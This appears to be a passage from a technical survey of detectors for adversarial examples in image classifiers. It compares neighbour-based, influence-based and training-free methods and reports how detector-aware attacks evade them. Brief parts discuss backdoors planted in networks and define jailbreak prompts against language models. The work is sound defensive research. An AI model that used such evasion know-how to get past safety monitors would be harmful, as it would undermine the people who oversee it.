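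All the classes share one covariance matrix because a single class often has too few examples to estimate its own, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while a ResNet-34 embedding has 512 numbers, so a matrix estimated from one class would have no inverse. Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which is that if each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as the output of the network's last layer. In their tests, assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean by this distance was about as accurate as the network itself.

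The summary doesn't grow with the training set. With C classes and embeddings of d numbers, it contains Cd + d² numbers. For one layer of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the summary takes about 1 MB, compared with 100 MB for all the embeddings. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it takes 25 MB instead of 10.5 GB. Checking an ImageNet input takes about 6 million multiply-adds, compared with 2.6 billion for an exact neighbour search.

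The full detector computes scores at several layers and combines them with a logistic regression. It averages the early layers' outputs over all positions in the image to keep the matrices small. Before the final scoring at each layer, it also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. This requires a backward pass through the network, so the full detector takes more computation than the figure above.

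Lee and colleagues compared it with LID on a ResNet-34, training each detector on the attack it would face. These are the AUCs:

| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 99.69% | 96.28% | 88.51% | 82.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 99.94% | 99.57% | 91.57% | 95.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | LID | 98.73% | 96.89% | 71.95% | 78.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 99.77% | 96.90% | 85.26% | 91.77% |

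The Mahalanobis detector, trained only on FGSM, reached 93.90% against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.53% for LID. A detector that uses a summary can therefore beat one that uses neighbours, at least against attacks that ignore the detector. But the result depends on the test, and against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, also with a ResNet-34, Cohen and colleagues measured only 62.05% for the Mahalanobis detector, well below NNIF.

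The summary loses detail within each class. Suppose the panda images form two separate groups, close-ups and distant shots. Their mean lies between the groups, where there may be no real panda images. An attacked image that lands there gets an excellent score, although a neighbour search would show that it is far from every training example. Sharing one covariance matrix also gives a tightly packed class the same tolerance as a widely spread one.

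Ignoring local detail can help against an attack aimed at neighbours. In the detector-aware test of NNIF on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector was the only one of the four whose accuracy rose, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the way it models each class as a whole. But the Mahalanobis detector is easier to attack directly, because its score changes smoothly with the image and doesn't depend on a list of neighbours, which would interfere with the gradient.

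## Can influence be computed fast enough to screen inputs?

A detector could compute rough influence scores for one input in a fraction of a second, even with a training set as large as ImageNet. It is less clear whether rough scores would detect attacks. The fastest methods lose much of their accuracy, and researchers have mostly tested them on language models with ordinary inputs. Only one fast influence-based method appears to have a published test on adversarial examples, and in that test the method judged all the inputs together instead of one at a time.

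### What current methods achieve

Li and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using about 233,000 training examples. To measure accuracy, they retrained the model on subsets of the data and calculated the Spearman correlation between each method's predicted outputs and the retrained models' actual outputs. The table gives the results for a batch of 487 queries (the inputs to explain). TrackStar, LoGra and LoRIF (Li and colleagues' own method) all store compressed gradients. A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.

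| Method | Correlation with retraining | Stored data | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, large | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar, large | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoRIF, small | 0.14 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 seconds |
| LoGra, small | 0.14 | 36 GiB | 16 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
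| Embedding similarity | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

EK-FAC was the most accurate, but it recomputes the training gradients and took about two and a half minutes per query on average. Embedding similarity was the fastest but almost useless for predicting the effect of training examples. The accuracy of EK-FAC seems repeatable, because *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library for these methods, reports scores comparable to earlier published ones.

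The times in the table are misleading for a detector because they cover a whole batch. The large version of LoGra averages 0.43 seconds per query, but it spends about 96% of its time loading stored gradients, and it has to load all of them even for one query. A single query would therefore take more than three minutes. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) calculates its per-query figure in a similar way, leaving out work that can be done once in advance and dividing the rest by the number of queries. This is fair for a batch but not for inputs that arrive one at a time.

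### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The older methods try to speed up the product of the inverse Hessian and the input's gradient, v. Koh and Liang's faster solver, known as LiSSA, starts with v as its estimate and repeatedly replaces the estimate with

v + (I − H) · estimate

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With one parameter, H = 0.5 and v = 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach the right answer of 2. In a real network, each round estimates H from a few random training examples, so the result is noisy.

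*FastIF* timed influence queries on the language model BERT, with 14.7 million trainable parameters and about 390,000 training examples from MultiNLI, a sentence-pair task. The solver needed only one random example per round, over 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, if the results of up to four separate runs were averaged. With these settings, and with only 1,000 training examples scored, the time per query fell from 10.9 minutes to 3.1. Running the solver on four graphics cards cut it to 1.5 minutes. The solver probably takes most of the remaining time, so scoring even fewer examples would hardly help.

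Arnoldi iteration, which Schioppa and colleagues applied to influence functions in 2022, does more of the computation in advance. It multiplies the Hessian by a series of vectors to find the directions in which the training loss curves most. In those directions, inverting the Hessian only requires dividing by the curvature. The method then keeps each gradient's components in, say, 100 of these directions and ignores the rest. For ResNet-34, the 100 directions take up about 8.5 GB, but each training gradient shrinks from 21.3 million numbers to 100. Li and colleagues didn't test Arnoldi iteration, so its accuracy can't be compared with the figures in the table.

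EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the Hessian of each layer with a combination of two small matrices. One, A, describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other, S, does the same for the gradients at its outputs. As *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains, the inverse of the combination is the combination of the inverses:

(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹

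A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full Hessian has about 69 billion entries. The Kronecker factors A and S together have 524,288 entries. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The eigenvalue correction adjusts the estimated curvature in each direction and needs another pass through the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out because it didn't clearly improve their results. The assumption that two small matrices can describe a layer also introduces error. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that using more data to fit the matrices does not remove this error.

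All three methods still need a gradient for every training example, which also takes a lot of computation. EK-FAC stores no training gradients, which is why it needs only 2.1 GiB in the table but takes 20 hours.

### Storing smaller gradients

TracIn (2020) avoids the Hessian. When a network takes a training step on one example, its parameters move against that example's gradient. The loss on a test input then falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test input's gradient. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. A positive total marks a helpful example, whereas in Koh and Liang's formula a negative value does.

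TracIn needs a separate set of gradients for each checkpoint, so storing them for ten checkpoints of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 would take 43 TB. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The gradient similarity method in the table uses only the final network, so its low score of 0.06 is not a direct test of TracIn. However, LoGra scored 0.31 with the same amount of stored data, which suggests that curvature matters.

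TRAK (2023) shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients and also shrinks the Hessian. Reducing each ImageNet gradient for ResNet-50 to 4,096 two-byte numbers cuts the whole set from 131 TB to about 10.5 GB (1.28 million × 4,096 × 2 bytes), the same size as the embeddings needed for a neighbour search. Checking an input then takes four steps.

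1. Compute the input's gradient, which takes about 12 billion multiply-adds, three times as many as classifying it.
2. Shrink the gradient to 4,096 numbers. With an ordinary random matrix, this takes about 105 billion multiply-adds, more than all the other steps combined.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of the small Hessian, which takes about 17 million.
4. Compare it with all the stored gradients, which takes 5.2 billion.

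The total is about 122 billion multiply-adds, or 5 milliseconds on the processor assumed earlier. Recomputing the training gradients on that processor would take 10 minutes. Reading the stored gradients takes longer than this arithmetic, about 0.1 seconds from main memory or 1.5 seconds from a solid-state drive. The developer still has to compute and shrink every training gradient once, and again whenever the network changes.

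LoGra (2024) makes the second step much more efficient by shrinking the input side and the output side of each layer separately. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, it might reduce the inputs to 96 numbers and the outputs to 384. The two random matrices would then have about 1.25 million entries in total, compared with 87 billion for a single matrix that shrank the flattened gradient to the same size.

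LoRIF goes further by storing each compressed gradient as one column and one row of numbers whose product approximates it. For a 96 by 96 gradient, this means storing 192 numbers instead of 9,216. In a test by Li and colleagues, this and a simpler version of the Hessian cut the time for a batch from 211 seconds to 7. They also removed single examples from a training set of 1,024, retrained, and compared the measured effects with LoRIF's predictions. The correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for LoGra.

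Heavy compression makes the estimates worse. The small version of LoGra in the table kept one number for every 1,024 parameters, and its correlation with retraining was less than half that of the large version, which kept one for every 64. The ImageNet example keeps one for every 6,250. The networks and methods differ, so we can't predict the accuracy of the ImageNet estimates from this comparison, but it is probably not high.

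The errors may be especially harmful for NNIF, because it uses only the most extreme scores. Shrinking gradients to 4,096 numbers adds a random error of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, to the cosine similarity between two gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1. That error is small for a single pair, but among 1.28 million training images with gradients unrelated to the input's, the highest score would be about 0.08 by chance. If the truly helpful examples don't score well above that, random images will fill the detector's list. Random images tend to be far from any input, so a clean input would look more like an attacked one. Retraining the logistic regression on the noisy scores could adjust the threshold, but it couldn't restore the lost difference between clean and attacked inputs.

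### Using only the last layer

Restricting influence to the last layer avoids both the storage problem and the random error. A last-layer gradient is the list of prediction errors multiplied by the embedding. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the full gradient of this layer has about 2 million numbers, but the detector needs to store only the 1,000 errors and the 2,048 numbers of the embedding for each image. This takes about 15.6 GB for the whole training set.

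If the developer uses the approximation behind EK-FAC, the Hessian has the same two-part structure. The detector multiplies the input's errors by one small inverse matrix and its embedding by the other. It then computes two short dot products for each training example, which takes 3.9 billion multiply-adds in total. Last-layer influence therefore takes little more computation than an exact neighbour search.

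*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It reports that the gradient structure relevant to influence is concentrated in the output layer. Most of the prediction error there falls on a tiny set of possible next words, so the method can also store the errors compactly.

For a detector, the drawback is that last-layer influence depends on the input only through its embedding, which the network also uses to compute its probabilities and label. If an attacker makes an image's embedding match that of a real school bus, the influence scores and neighbours will match too. Gradients from earlier layers could still differ, and comparing last-layer NNIF scores with full ones would show whether that difference helps to detect attacks.

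### Searching only among the neighbours

FastIF saves the most time by scoring only the training examples nearest to the input. Without this step, a query took more than two hours. With 1,000 neighbours and the faster solver on four graphics cards, it took about a minute and a half.

To measure what the shortcut missed, FastIF scored the whole training set and checked how many of the most influential examples were among the neighbours. The nearest 50,000 neighbours, about an eighth of the training set, included close to 60% of them, and the nearest 5,000 included about 20%. Random samples of the same sizes would have included roughly 13% and 1.3%. The search therefore did much better than random selection, but the nearest 5,000 still missed most of the influential examples.

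The paper also reports correlations above 99% between the fast and full scores. These correlations can only cover examples that both methods scored, so they show that the faster solver is accurate but not whether the neighbour search finds the right examples.

This shortcut may remove the signal NNIF relies on. NNIF flags an input when its helpful examples lie unusually far away, and a search limited to neighbours can't return distant examples. In the earlier panda example, the helpful examples ranked 4th, 11th and 19th for the clean image and 95th, 160th and 240th for the attacked copy. A detector that scores only the 50 nearest images still finds all three for the clean image. For the attacked copy, it misses all three and returns the most helpful of the 50 instead, so the ranks can't exceed 50 and the distances shrink too.

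This argument is based on how the two methods work, and the FastIF experiments don't test it on attacked inputs. The distances might still help detect attacks, since an attacked image's nearest neighbours can be further away than a clean image's. But a detector that relied on those distances wouldn't need to calculate influence.

A random sample of the training set, like the one Cohen and colleagues used for testing, avoids the problem because it contains both near and distant examples. But it saves much less time, since their sample made scoring only about five times faster.

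FastIF's results also raise doubt about how far NNIF's findings on images apply to text. In NNIF's image tests, the harmful examples were far from the input. In FastIF, when the model classified a sentence pair correctly, the neighbour search tended to find more of the most harmful examples than of the most helpful ones.

### A map from neighbours to influential examples

Cohen and colleagues proposed a different shortcut, a precomputed map from an input's nearest neighbours to the training examples with the most influence. They described it in two sentences as a possible solution and did not build it for the paper.

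One way to build the map would be to treat each training image as a new input, calculate its most helpful examples once and store the list. To check a real input, the detector would find its neighbours, look up their lists and measure the distances from the input to the listed examples. With 50 helpful examples per image, the lists for CIFAR-10 would take up only about 10 MB.

The map would also need a separate list for each label. An attacked image of a panda labelled "school bus" may have pandas as neighbours, and their ordinary lists contain the examples that support "panda", while NNIF needs those that support "school bus". Storing a list for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raises the size to only about 100 MB, but it requires 24 billion influence scores, about 260 times as many as fitting NNIF to one attack. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would require more than a quadrillion scores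 and 256 GB of lists.

The map should work best when the input is close to its neighbours, because similar embeddings lead to similar last-layer influences. Attacked inputs are often further from the training data, so the map may be least accurate for them. The resulting errors could make an attack easier or harder to detect, as with approximate neighbour search.

Cohen and colleagues' own version is simpler. It scores each training example's influence on each class, then averages each class's scores over the input's neighbours. This is closer to a weighted form of DkNN's vote than to NNIF. It would leave out the distances to the helpful examples, which contributed most to detection in NNIF's tests.

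*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a related system for image generators, in which a small model is trained to rank training images by their influence on a generated picture. The slow method it imitates took two hours per picture to score 100,000 candidates. Collecting examples for the ranking model took 1,250 hours of graphics-card time on one dataset, but training it took only about one. The tests show that a model can learn to predict influence rankings from examples, but not that its predictions would be accurate on images that an attacker has designed to mislead a network.

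### Offline attribution and live screening

Most of these methods were designed for offline work, where speed matters less. A company that finds a suspicious classification in yesterday's logs can wait minutes or hours to learn which training examples were responsible, so even EK-FAC is practical.

Of the methods above, last-layer influence and heavily compressed gradients seem fast enough to screen live inputs if the stored data fit in memory. FastIF takes a minute and a half on four graphics cards, which is far too slow.

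An operator could also use two detectors in sequence. A fast one, such as the Mahalanobis detector, would check every input, and a slower one based on influence would check only the inputs that the first flagged. If the first detector flags 5% of inputs, the average computation per input for the second falls by a factor of 20. The second detector can remove false alarms but can't catch an attack that the first one missed, so the first needs a threshold strict enough to flag nearly all attacks.

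### Has a fast method detected adversarial examples?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) suggests this two-stage arrangement for its own detector, which appears to be the only fast influence-based method with a published test on adversarial examples. The detector builds on work by Kreer and colleagues, who estimate influence without gradients for individual examples or an inverse Hessian.

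The method starts from the trained network and takes many small, noisy training steps, while a pull keeps the parameters near their original values. This produces a series of slightly different networks. The detector records each network's loss on an input, using the label the original network predicted, and does the same for a set of trusted clean examples. If the loss on the input depends on the same parameters as the losses on the trusted examples, they should rise and fall together. Kreer and colleagues show that the covariance between two examples' losses is approximately the damped influence of one example on the other.

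The trusted set can be small and doesn't have to come from the training data. The cost per input depends on the number of sampled networks, so it doesn't grow with the training set. Averaged over a large batch, the method took about 120 milliseconds per image with 2,000 networks on a powerful graphics card, and it would take about 15 milliseconds with 250. To check inputs as they arrive, a developer could save the 250 networks, which would take up about 11 GB for a ResNet-18, and run each input through all of them.

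On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 98.2% against PGD and 97.2% against AutoAttack, the two strongest attacks. It was 88.8% against Square, which uses only the network's outputs, and 88.0% against FGSM. These results are good, but they come from an offline version that compares all the test inputs with one another and places similar ones close together on a map. Keenan and colleagues note that this version probably benefits from having many anomalous inputs that resemble each other. That advantage would mostly disappear in live use, where attacks may be rare and arrive one at a time.

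Keenan and colleagues also tested an online version, but not on adversarial examples. Most of those tests used backdoors, which are hidden rules planted in a network during training so that a trigger in the input produces a chosen output. On image networks with backdoors, the best online version scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the offline version scored 0.97. The theory behind the method also fits backdoors better. A backdoor has to use parameters that hardly affect clean inputs, because otherwise it would reduce the network's normal accuracy. An adversarial example has no such constraint, since it exploits a network that nobody has tampered with. Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on adversarial examples preliminary, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

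No published work appears to test EK-FAC, TracIn, TRAK or LoGra as a detector of adversarial examples. Such a test would not be difficult on small images. A researcher could run NNIF on the same attacked images several times, changing only the method that selects the helpful examples, and compare the AUCs and the time per image. The comparison should include a random choice of examples with the predicted label, since an influence method that can't beat that isn't worth the computation.

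Such a test is needed even for methods that accurately predict the results of retraining. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the related security task of finding the training examples that an attacker has corrupted to cause a particular mistake. These examples should strongly influence the mistake, but a straightforward use of EK-FAC, the most accurate method in the comparison by Li and colleagues, failed to identify them reliably.

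## Can a detector do without the training set?

A detector can run without the training set, and several recent ones catch far more attacks than DkNN or LID did in the same tests. They replace the stored examples with a second network, small networks that have learned how the classifier's layers normally relate to each other, or saved copies of the classifier from earlier in its training. Developers still need clean images to set most of them up. These detectors use few resources, but they share the older detectors' main weakness, since an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector still gets past the two best-known designs most of the time.

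### Comparing an input with altered copies of itself

He, Yang and colleagues (2022) replaced an input's stored neighbours with altered copies of the input in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*. Their detector, BEYOND, relies on a second network trained without labels to give similar embeddings to different versions of the same picture. BEYOND checks an input in four steps.

1. Make 50 altered copies of the input, for example by rotating it or shifting its colours.
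2. Run the input and the copies through the second network, which produces an embedding for each image and a label for each copy.
3. Count the copies whose label matches the one that the classifier gave the input.
4. Count the copies whose embedding is close to the input's own, and flag the input if either count is too low.

An attacker tunes the changes to exact pixel values, so rotating or recolouring the picture weakens them. If the classifier labels an attacked panda "school bus", the second network should still classify most of the rotated or recoloured copies as pandas. Clean images are enough to set the thresholds, so BEYOND needs no examples of attacks.

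The label check also compares two different networks, so it may detect an attack only because the attack fools one network and not the other. He et al. tested whether this explained their results by letting the attacker target the second network's labels too. The AUC on CIFAR-100 was still 90.58%, so BEYOND doesn't depend only on attacks failing to fool the second network.

A weak second network limits BEYOND. On ImageNet, the classifier labelled 80.86% of clean images correctly and the second network labelled 68.30% correctly, so the two must disagree on at least 12% of them. The label threshold therefore has to be loose to avoid false alarms. At a 5% false positive rate, BEYOND caught 89.80% of PGD attacks on ImageNet but only 61.05% of FGSM attacks.

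### Checking whether the layers fit together

Yun and colleagues avoid the second large network with a detector called RLT (Recovery and Logit Testing), which looks for inconsistencies between the classifier's own layers. In 12 combinations of dataset and network, they found that the effect of an attack tends to grow sharply at a few layers, and RLT builds on this pattern. At least one layer magnified the difference between the clean and altered image beyond its normal range for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images with a harmless crop, flip or random noise. In the attacked images, the largest jump made up 70% of the total growth on average.

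A detector in use has no clean version of the input for comparison, so RLT's recovery test uses small networks trained on clean images to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the final embedding. When an attack makes a model classify a panda as a school bus, the final embedding resembles a bus's, so the small networks reconstruct the earlier outputs of a bus. These match the actual earlier outputs poorly, because the actual outputs still resemble a panda's. DkNN also checks for this mismatch between early and late layers, but it needs stored neighbours to do so.

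The recovery score depends on both the size of the errors and how unevenly they fall across the layers:

RT = (log n − H) · log(average error)

Here n is the number of layers checked, and H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. Entropy is highest, at log n, when all the shares are equal. With three layers and errors of 1, 1 and 6, H is 0.08 and the score is about 1.0. If the same total error were spread evenly, the score would be zero.

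The second half of RLT, the logit test, covers the last step from the embedding to the class scores. It learns up to six image transformations that barely change the classifier's predictions on clean images but do change its layer outputs. An input gets a high score if the transformations change its prediction a lot relative to its layer outputs.

RLT puts the two scores on a common scale by ranking each one against clean images and converting the rank to a position on the normal curve. It then squares the two values and adds them. For example, if an input's recovery score is higher than that of 97.7% of clean images and its logit score is higher than that of 84%, the two values are 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 5. If the two scores were independent, about 8% of clean images would have a total of at least 5, so a detector with a 5% false positive rate would not flag this input.

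Developers therefore still need clean data to train the small networks and set the threshold. They can then delete the images, because the networks' parameters contain the information the detector needs from them.

### Keeping a few examples

Some detectors keep the reference set but use fewer examples from it in each check. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) compares an input with one slightly randomised copy of itself and one stored image from the predicted class. For each of these three images, the method takes a small attack step towards each of the four most likely classes and records the direction in which the network's outputs move. These directions should agree if the input is clean, but they tend to differ if it has been attacked, because the image came from a class other than the predicted one.

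On CIFAR-10, this method's AUC was 99.7% against PGD and 96.4% against Carlini-Wagner. But the stored image is the input's nearest neighbour in the predicted class, so the detector has to search a reference set of 20,000 images for CIFAR-10 or 10,000 for ImageNet. It also needs 12 gradients per input. Wu and colleagues didn't test a version with one fixed image per class, which wouldn't need the search.

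*GradID* (December 2025) needs as few as 50 clean images. For each image, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's parameters, which last-layer influence also uses. It adds the input's gradient to those of the clean images and flags the input if the estimated dimension of the set changes by an unusual amount. On CIFAR-10, it detected 92.7% to 100% of attacks, depending on the type.

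Those rates probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. First, the thresholds are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values for clean images, so about 20% of clean inputs would fall outside them. Second, the published procedure uses the input's true label, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The last-layer gradient scales with the prediction error. With the true label, that error is tiny for a clean image that the network classifies confidently and correctly, and close to 1 for an image it misclassifies, so almost any mistake would stand out, whether or not an attacker caused it. The paper also leaves detector-aware attacks to future work.

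*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, October 2026) adds a secret to the comparison with neighbours. It makes a second version of each image by rounding every pixel value to a prime number. A value of 0.38, for example, becomes 0.37 or 0.41, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. The detector compares the input's neighbourhood among the embeddings with its neighbourhood among the rounded images. An attack should move the embedding a long way but the rounded image only a little, so the two neighbourhoods should no longer match.

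On CIFAR-10, the method correctly classified 97.8% of inputs as clean or attacked when the attack was PGD. Its accuracy was lowest on blurred images, at 85.7%. Kaul and colleagues count blur as an attack, but in a camera system, flagging every blurred picture would cause false alarms. The method also needs stored clean images and cluster centres, so it doesn't solve the storage problem.

### Storing networks instead of images

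*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents TRAIT, a detector that replaces the training data with a record of the training run. Developers save about 100 copies of the network as it learns. TRAIT computes each copy's loss on the input, using the label that the final network predicted. These losses form a curve that shows how the network came to its answer during training. TRAIT filters the curve and applies a Fourier transform. A separate model, trained only on clean inputs' curves processed the same way, then classifies the new curve as normal or abnormal.

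Gao and colleagues report detection above 97% at a 1% false positive rate on images, text and audio, and say the method holds up against strong detector-aware attacks. But the method can take more storage than the data it replaces. A hundred copies of a ResNet-18 take about 4.5 GB, while one layer of embeddings for the whole CIFAR-10 training set takes about 0.03 to 0.1 GB for common networks. Each check also takes as much computation as classifying the input 100 times.

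*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) addresses the need to rebuild a detector whenever the classifier changes. For each input, its detector builds a graph from the outputs of four of the classifier's layers, so the nodes are layers, not training examples. Developers train the detector on clean and attacked images. When they replace the classifier, they keep the part that processes the graph and train only a small adapter for the new network.

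The adapted detector had an average AUC of 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for one trained from scratch on the new classifier. But with only 1% of the new training data, the one trained from scratch did better, with 78.9% against 76.4%. The adapted detector also needs the old classifier to run alongside the new one, so a company that moved from a ResNet-18 to the much smaller MobileNetV2 to reduce computation would lose that benefit.

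### A shared benchmark and its disagreement with older scores

Yun and colleagues tested several of these detectors on the same attacks, using a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. The table gives AUCs against attacks that weren't in the detectors' training data. The last two rows show each half of RLT separately.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Square | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD |
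|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 61.55% | 51.22% | 59.46% | 89.16% | 78.00% |
| LID | 71.08% | 61.33% | 66.18% | 90.32% | 52.56% |
| Latent Neighborhood Graph | 98.51% | 63.14% | 94.71% | 96.85% | 89.61% |
| BEYOND | 98.89% | 99.28% | 99.27% | 97.59% | 96.26% |
| Recovery test | 99.93% | 96.89% | 85.38% | 94.31% | 99.99% |
| Logit test | 97.50% | 98.61% | 97.47% | 96.18% | 97.89% |

The full RLT detector reached 97.60% against FGSM and 99.99% against PGD on ImageNet. Combining the two tests doesn't always help, since RLT scored 95.95% against Square on CIFAR-10, less than the logit test alone. Against Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, RLT scored 91.19%, below BEYOND's 95.46%.

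These results favour the newer detectors, but the older ones had done much better elsewhere. DkNN's AUC against PGD has ranged from near guessing to near perfect:

| Tested by | Dataset | Network | DkNN's AUC against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 51.22% |
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 86.83% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 99.3% |
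| Wu and colleagues | ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 60.3% |
| Yun and colleagues | ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 78.00% |

The networks, the attack strengths and the detector's settings all differ. The benchmark follows the set-up of Abusnaina and colleagues, whose scores for DkNN were already far below those in the NNIF paper. Attack strength can't be the whole explanation, because DkNN did worse on ImageNet in the tests by Wu and colleagues than in those by Yun and colleagues. Wu and colleagues allowed changes about three times as large, which should have made the attacks easier to detect.

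The CIFAR-10 scores that He and colleagues give for DkNN match those of Abusnaina and colleagues to the second decimal place. Yun and colleagues report averages over five runs, but these differ from the earlier scores by less than 0.1 points. The three papers therefore provide about one independent test of DkNN, under one set of conditions.

BEYOND's scores vary too. Kaul and colleagues tested it against PGD on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and measured an F1-score of 0.70. This score combines precision with the share of attacks caught. If half of the inputs are attacks, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, only slightly less than BEYOND.

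The benchmark doesn't include NNIF. NNIF's AUC of 98.31% against PGD on CIFAR-10 is close to those of BEYOND and the two halves of RLT, but it was measured in a set-up where DkNN scored 36 points higher than in the benchmark, so these figures don't show whether the newer detectors are better than NNIF.

### How much cheaper are they?

Yun and colleagues report that BEYOND adds 20.62 million parameters to the ResNet-110 it protects, 11.91 times as many as the classifier has. RLT adds 2.59 million, or 1.49 times as many. These ratios are large partly because ResNet-110 is small. BEYOND adds slightly fewer parameters than a ResNet-34 has.

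On a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, neither detector saves much memory compared with storing one layer of embeddings. RLT's extra parameters take up about 10 MB and BEYOND's about 82 MB, while the ResNet-110 embeddings of all 50,000 training images would fit in 13 MB. The detectors save more on larger datasets, because their added networks don't have to grow with the number of images. Compared with storing training gradients for NNIF, both save far more memory.

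BEYOND may need more computation than its published figure. Both papers give 0.715 billion operations, which is roughly what one pass through a network of this size takes on a CIFAR-10 image. But BEYOND runs the input and 50 copies through its second network. If the figure covers only one pass, the true total is about 36 billion, more than a neighbour search across all the main blocks of a ResNet-34 needs. A graphics card can process the copies together, which keeps the delay short. In a timing test by He and colleagues, BEYOND took 1.12 seconds and the Latent Neighborhood Graph took 9.22. Using fewer copies would reduce the computation but lower accuracy somewhat.

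### Attacks aimed at the new detectors

He and colleagues argued that BEYOND should resist detector-aware attacks because passing one of its two checks makes it harder to pass the other. Getting the wrong label on all the copies takes a large change, while keeping their embeddings close to the input's takes a small one. In one set of their tests, the two goals conflicted over which way to move a pixel 48.5% to 55.7% of the time. That is weak support for the argument, since two unrelated goals would conflict at about half the pixels by chance.

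Stronger evidence comes from Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to fool a classifier and a detector together. Each step makes progress on one goal while avoiding changes that would undo progress on the other. With a 5% false positive rate and pixel changes of up to 0.01, the system's robust accuracy was 88.38% with BEYOND and 75.40% with RLT. When the limit rose to 8/255, about three times as much, accuracy fell to 13.80% with BEYOND, 33.70% with RLT, and zero with four older detectors in the same comparison.

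Yun and colleagues then attacked RLT more directly by minimising its score while changing the label. They replaced the steps that block gradients with smooth approximations, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. The table shows system robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8/255, counting only images that the classifier got right before the attack. Each range covers three settings for the weight the attack gave to evading the detector.

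| False positive rate | RLT alone | RLT with an adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.7% to 23.4% | 93.3% to 93.6% |
| 25% | 44.5% to 54.3% | 94.0% to 95.4% |
| 50% | 68.5% to 74.8% | 96.3% to 97.3% |

RLT alone stopped fewer than one attack in four at a 5% false positive rate. Robust accuracy fell each time the attack gave more weight to evading the detector, up to the largest weight tested, so a larger one could lower it further. BEYOND did worse under a comparable attack, with a robust accuracy of 19.45% at a 25% false positive rate.

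The results with adversarial training look much better, but it isn't clear how much RLT contributes to them. With the same kind of classifier, BEYOND reached 93.20% at a 25% false positive rate, although it was far weaker than RLT on its own. The classifier may account for most of the performance of both systems.

The attacks on these combined systems may also have been too weak. BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 94.5% under Orthogonal-PGD, but at most 84.4% under AutoAttack, which ignores the detector. Accuracy should be no higher when the attacker takes the detector into account, though the two tests may have used different networks. Tramèr's theorem raises a similar doubt about RLT. If the system withstands every change up to 8/255 on 93% of images, and the detector flags 5% of clean ones, then a slow classifier could get at least 88% of all the images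 right under changes up to 4/255. That would be remarkable for a network with fewer than two million parameters.

The detector by Wu and colleagues also did badly against an attacker who knew about it. Its AUC on ImageNet was at most 64.1%. However, the attack in that test fooled the classifier only 53.5% of the time, even though it could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range.

The two detectors from October 2026 held up better in their own tests. The one by Kaul and colleagues classified 84% to 90% of inputs correctly across three datasets, but the attacker didn't know its secret bits. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify only against detector-aware attacks, where its AUC averaged 87.7% and reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10. But they gave the attack's two goals equal weight in every test, and trying several weights would have been a harder test. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify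 classified only 70.8% of inputs correctly.

### Screening prompts for language models

Reference sets are a bigger problem for language models, whose training data can contain trillions of words. Language models also face different attacks, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak doesn't have to be a slightly altered version of a harmless prompt.

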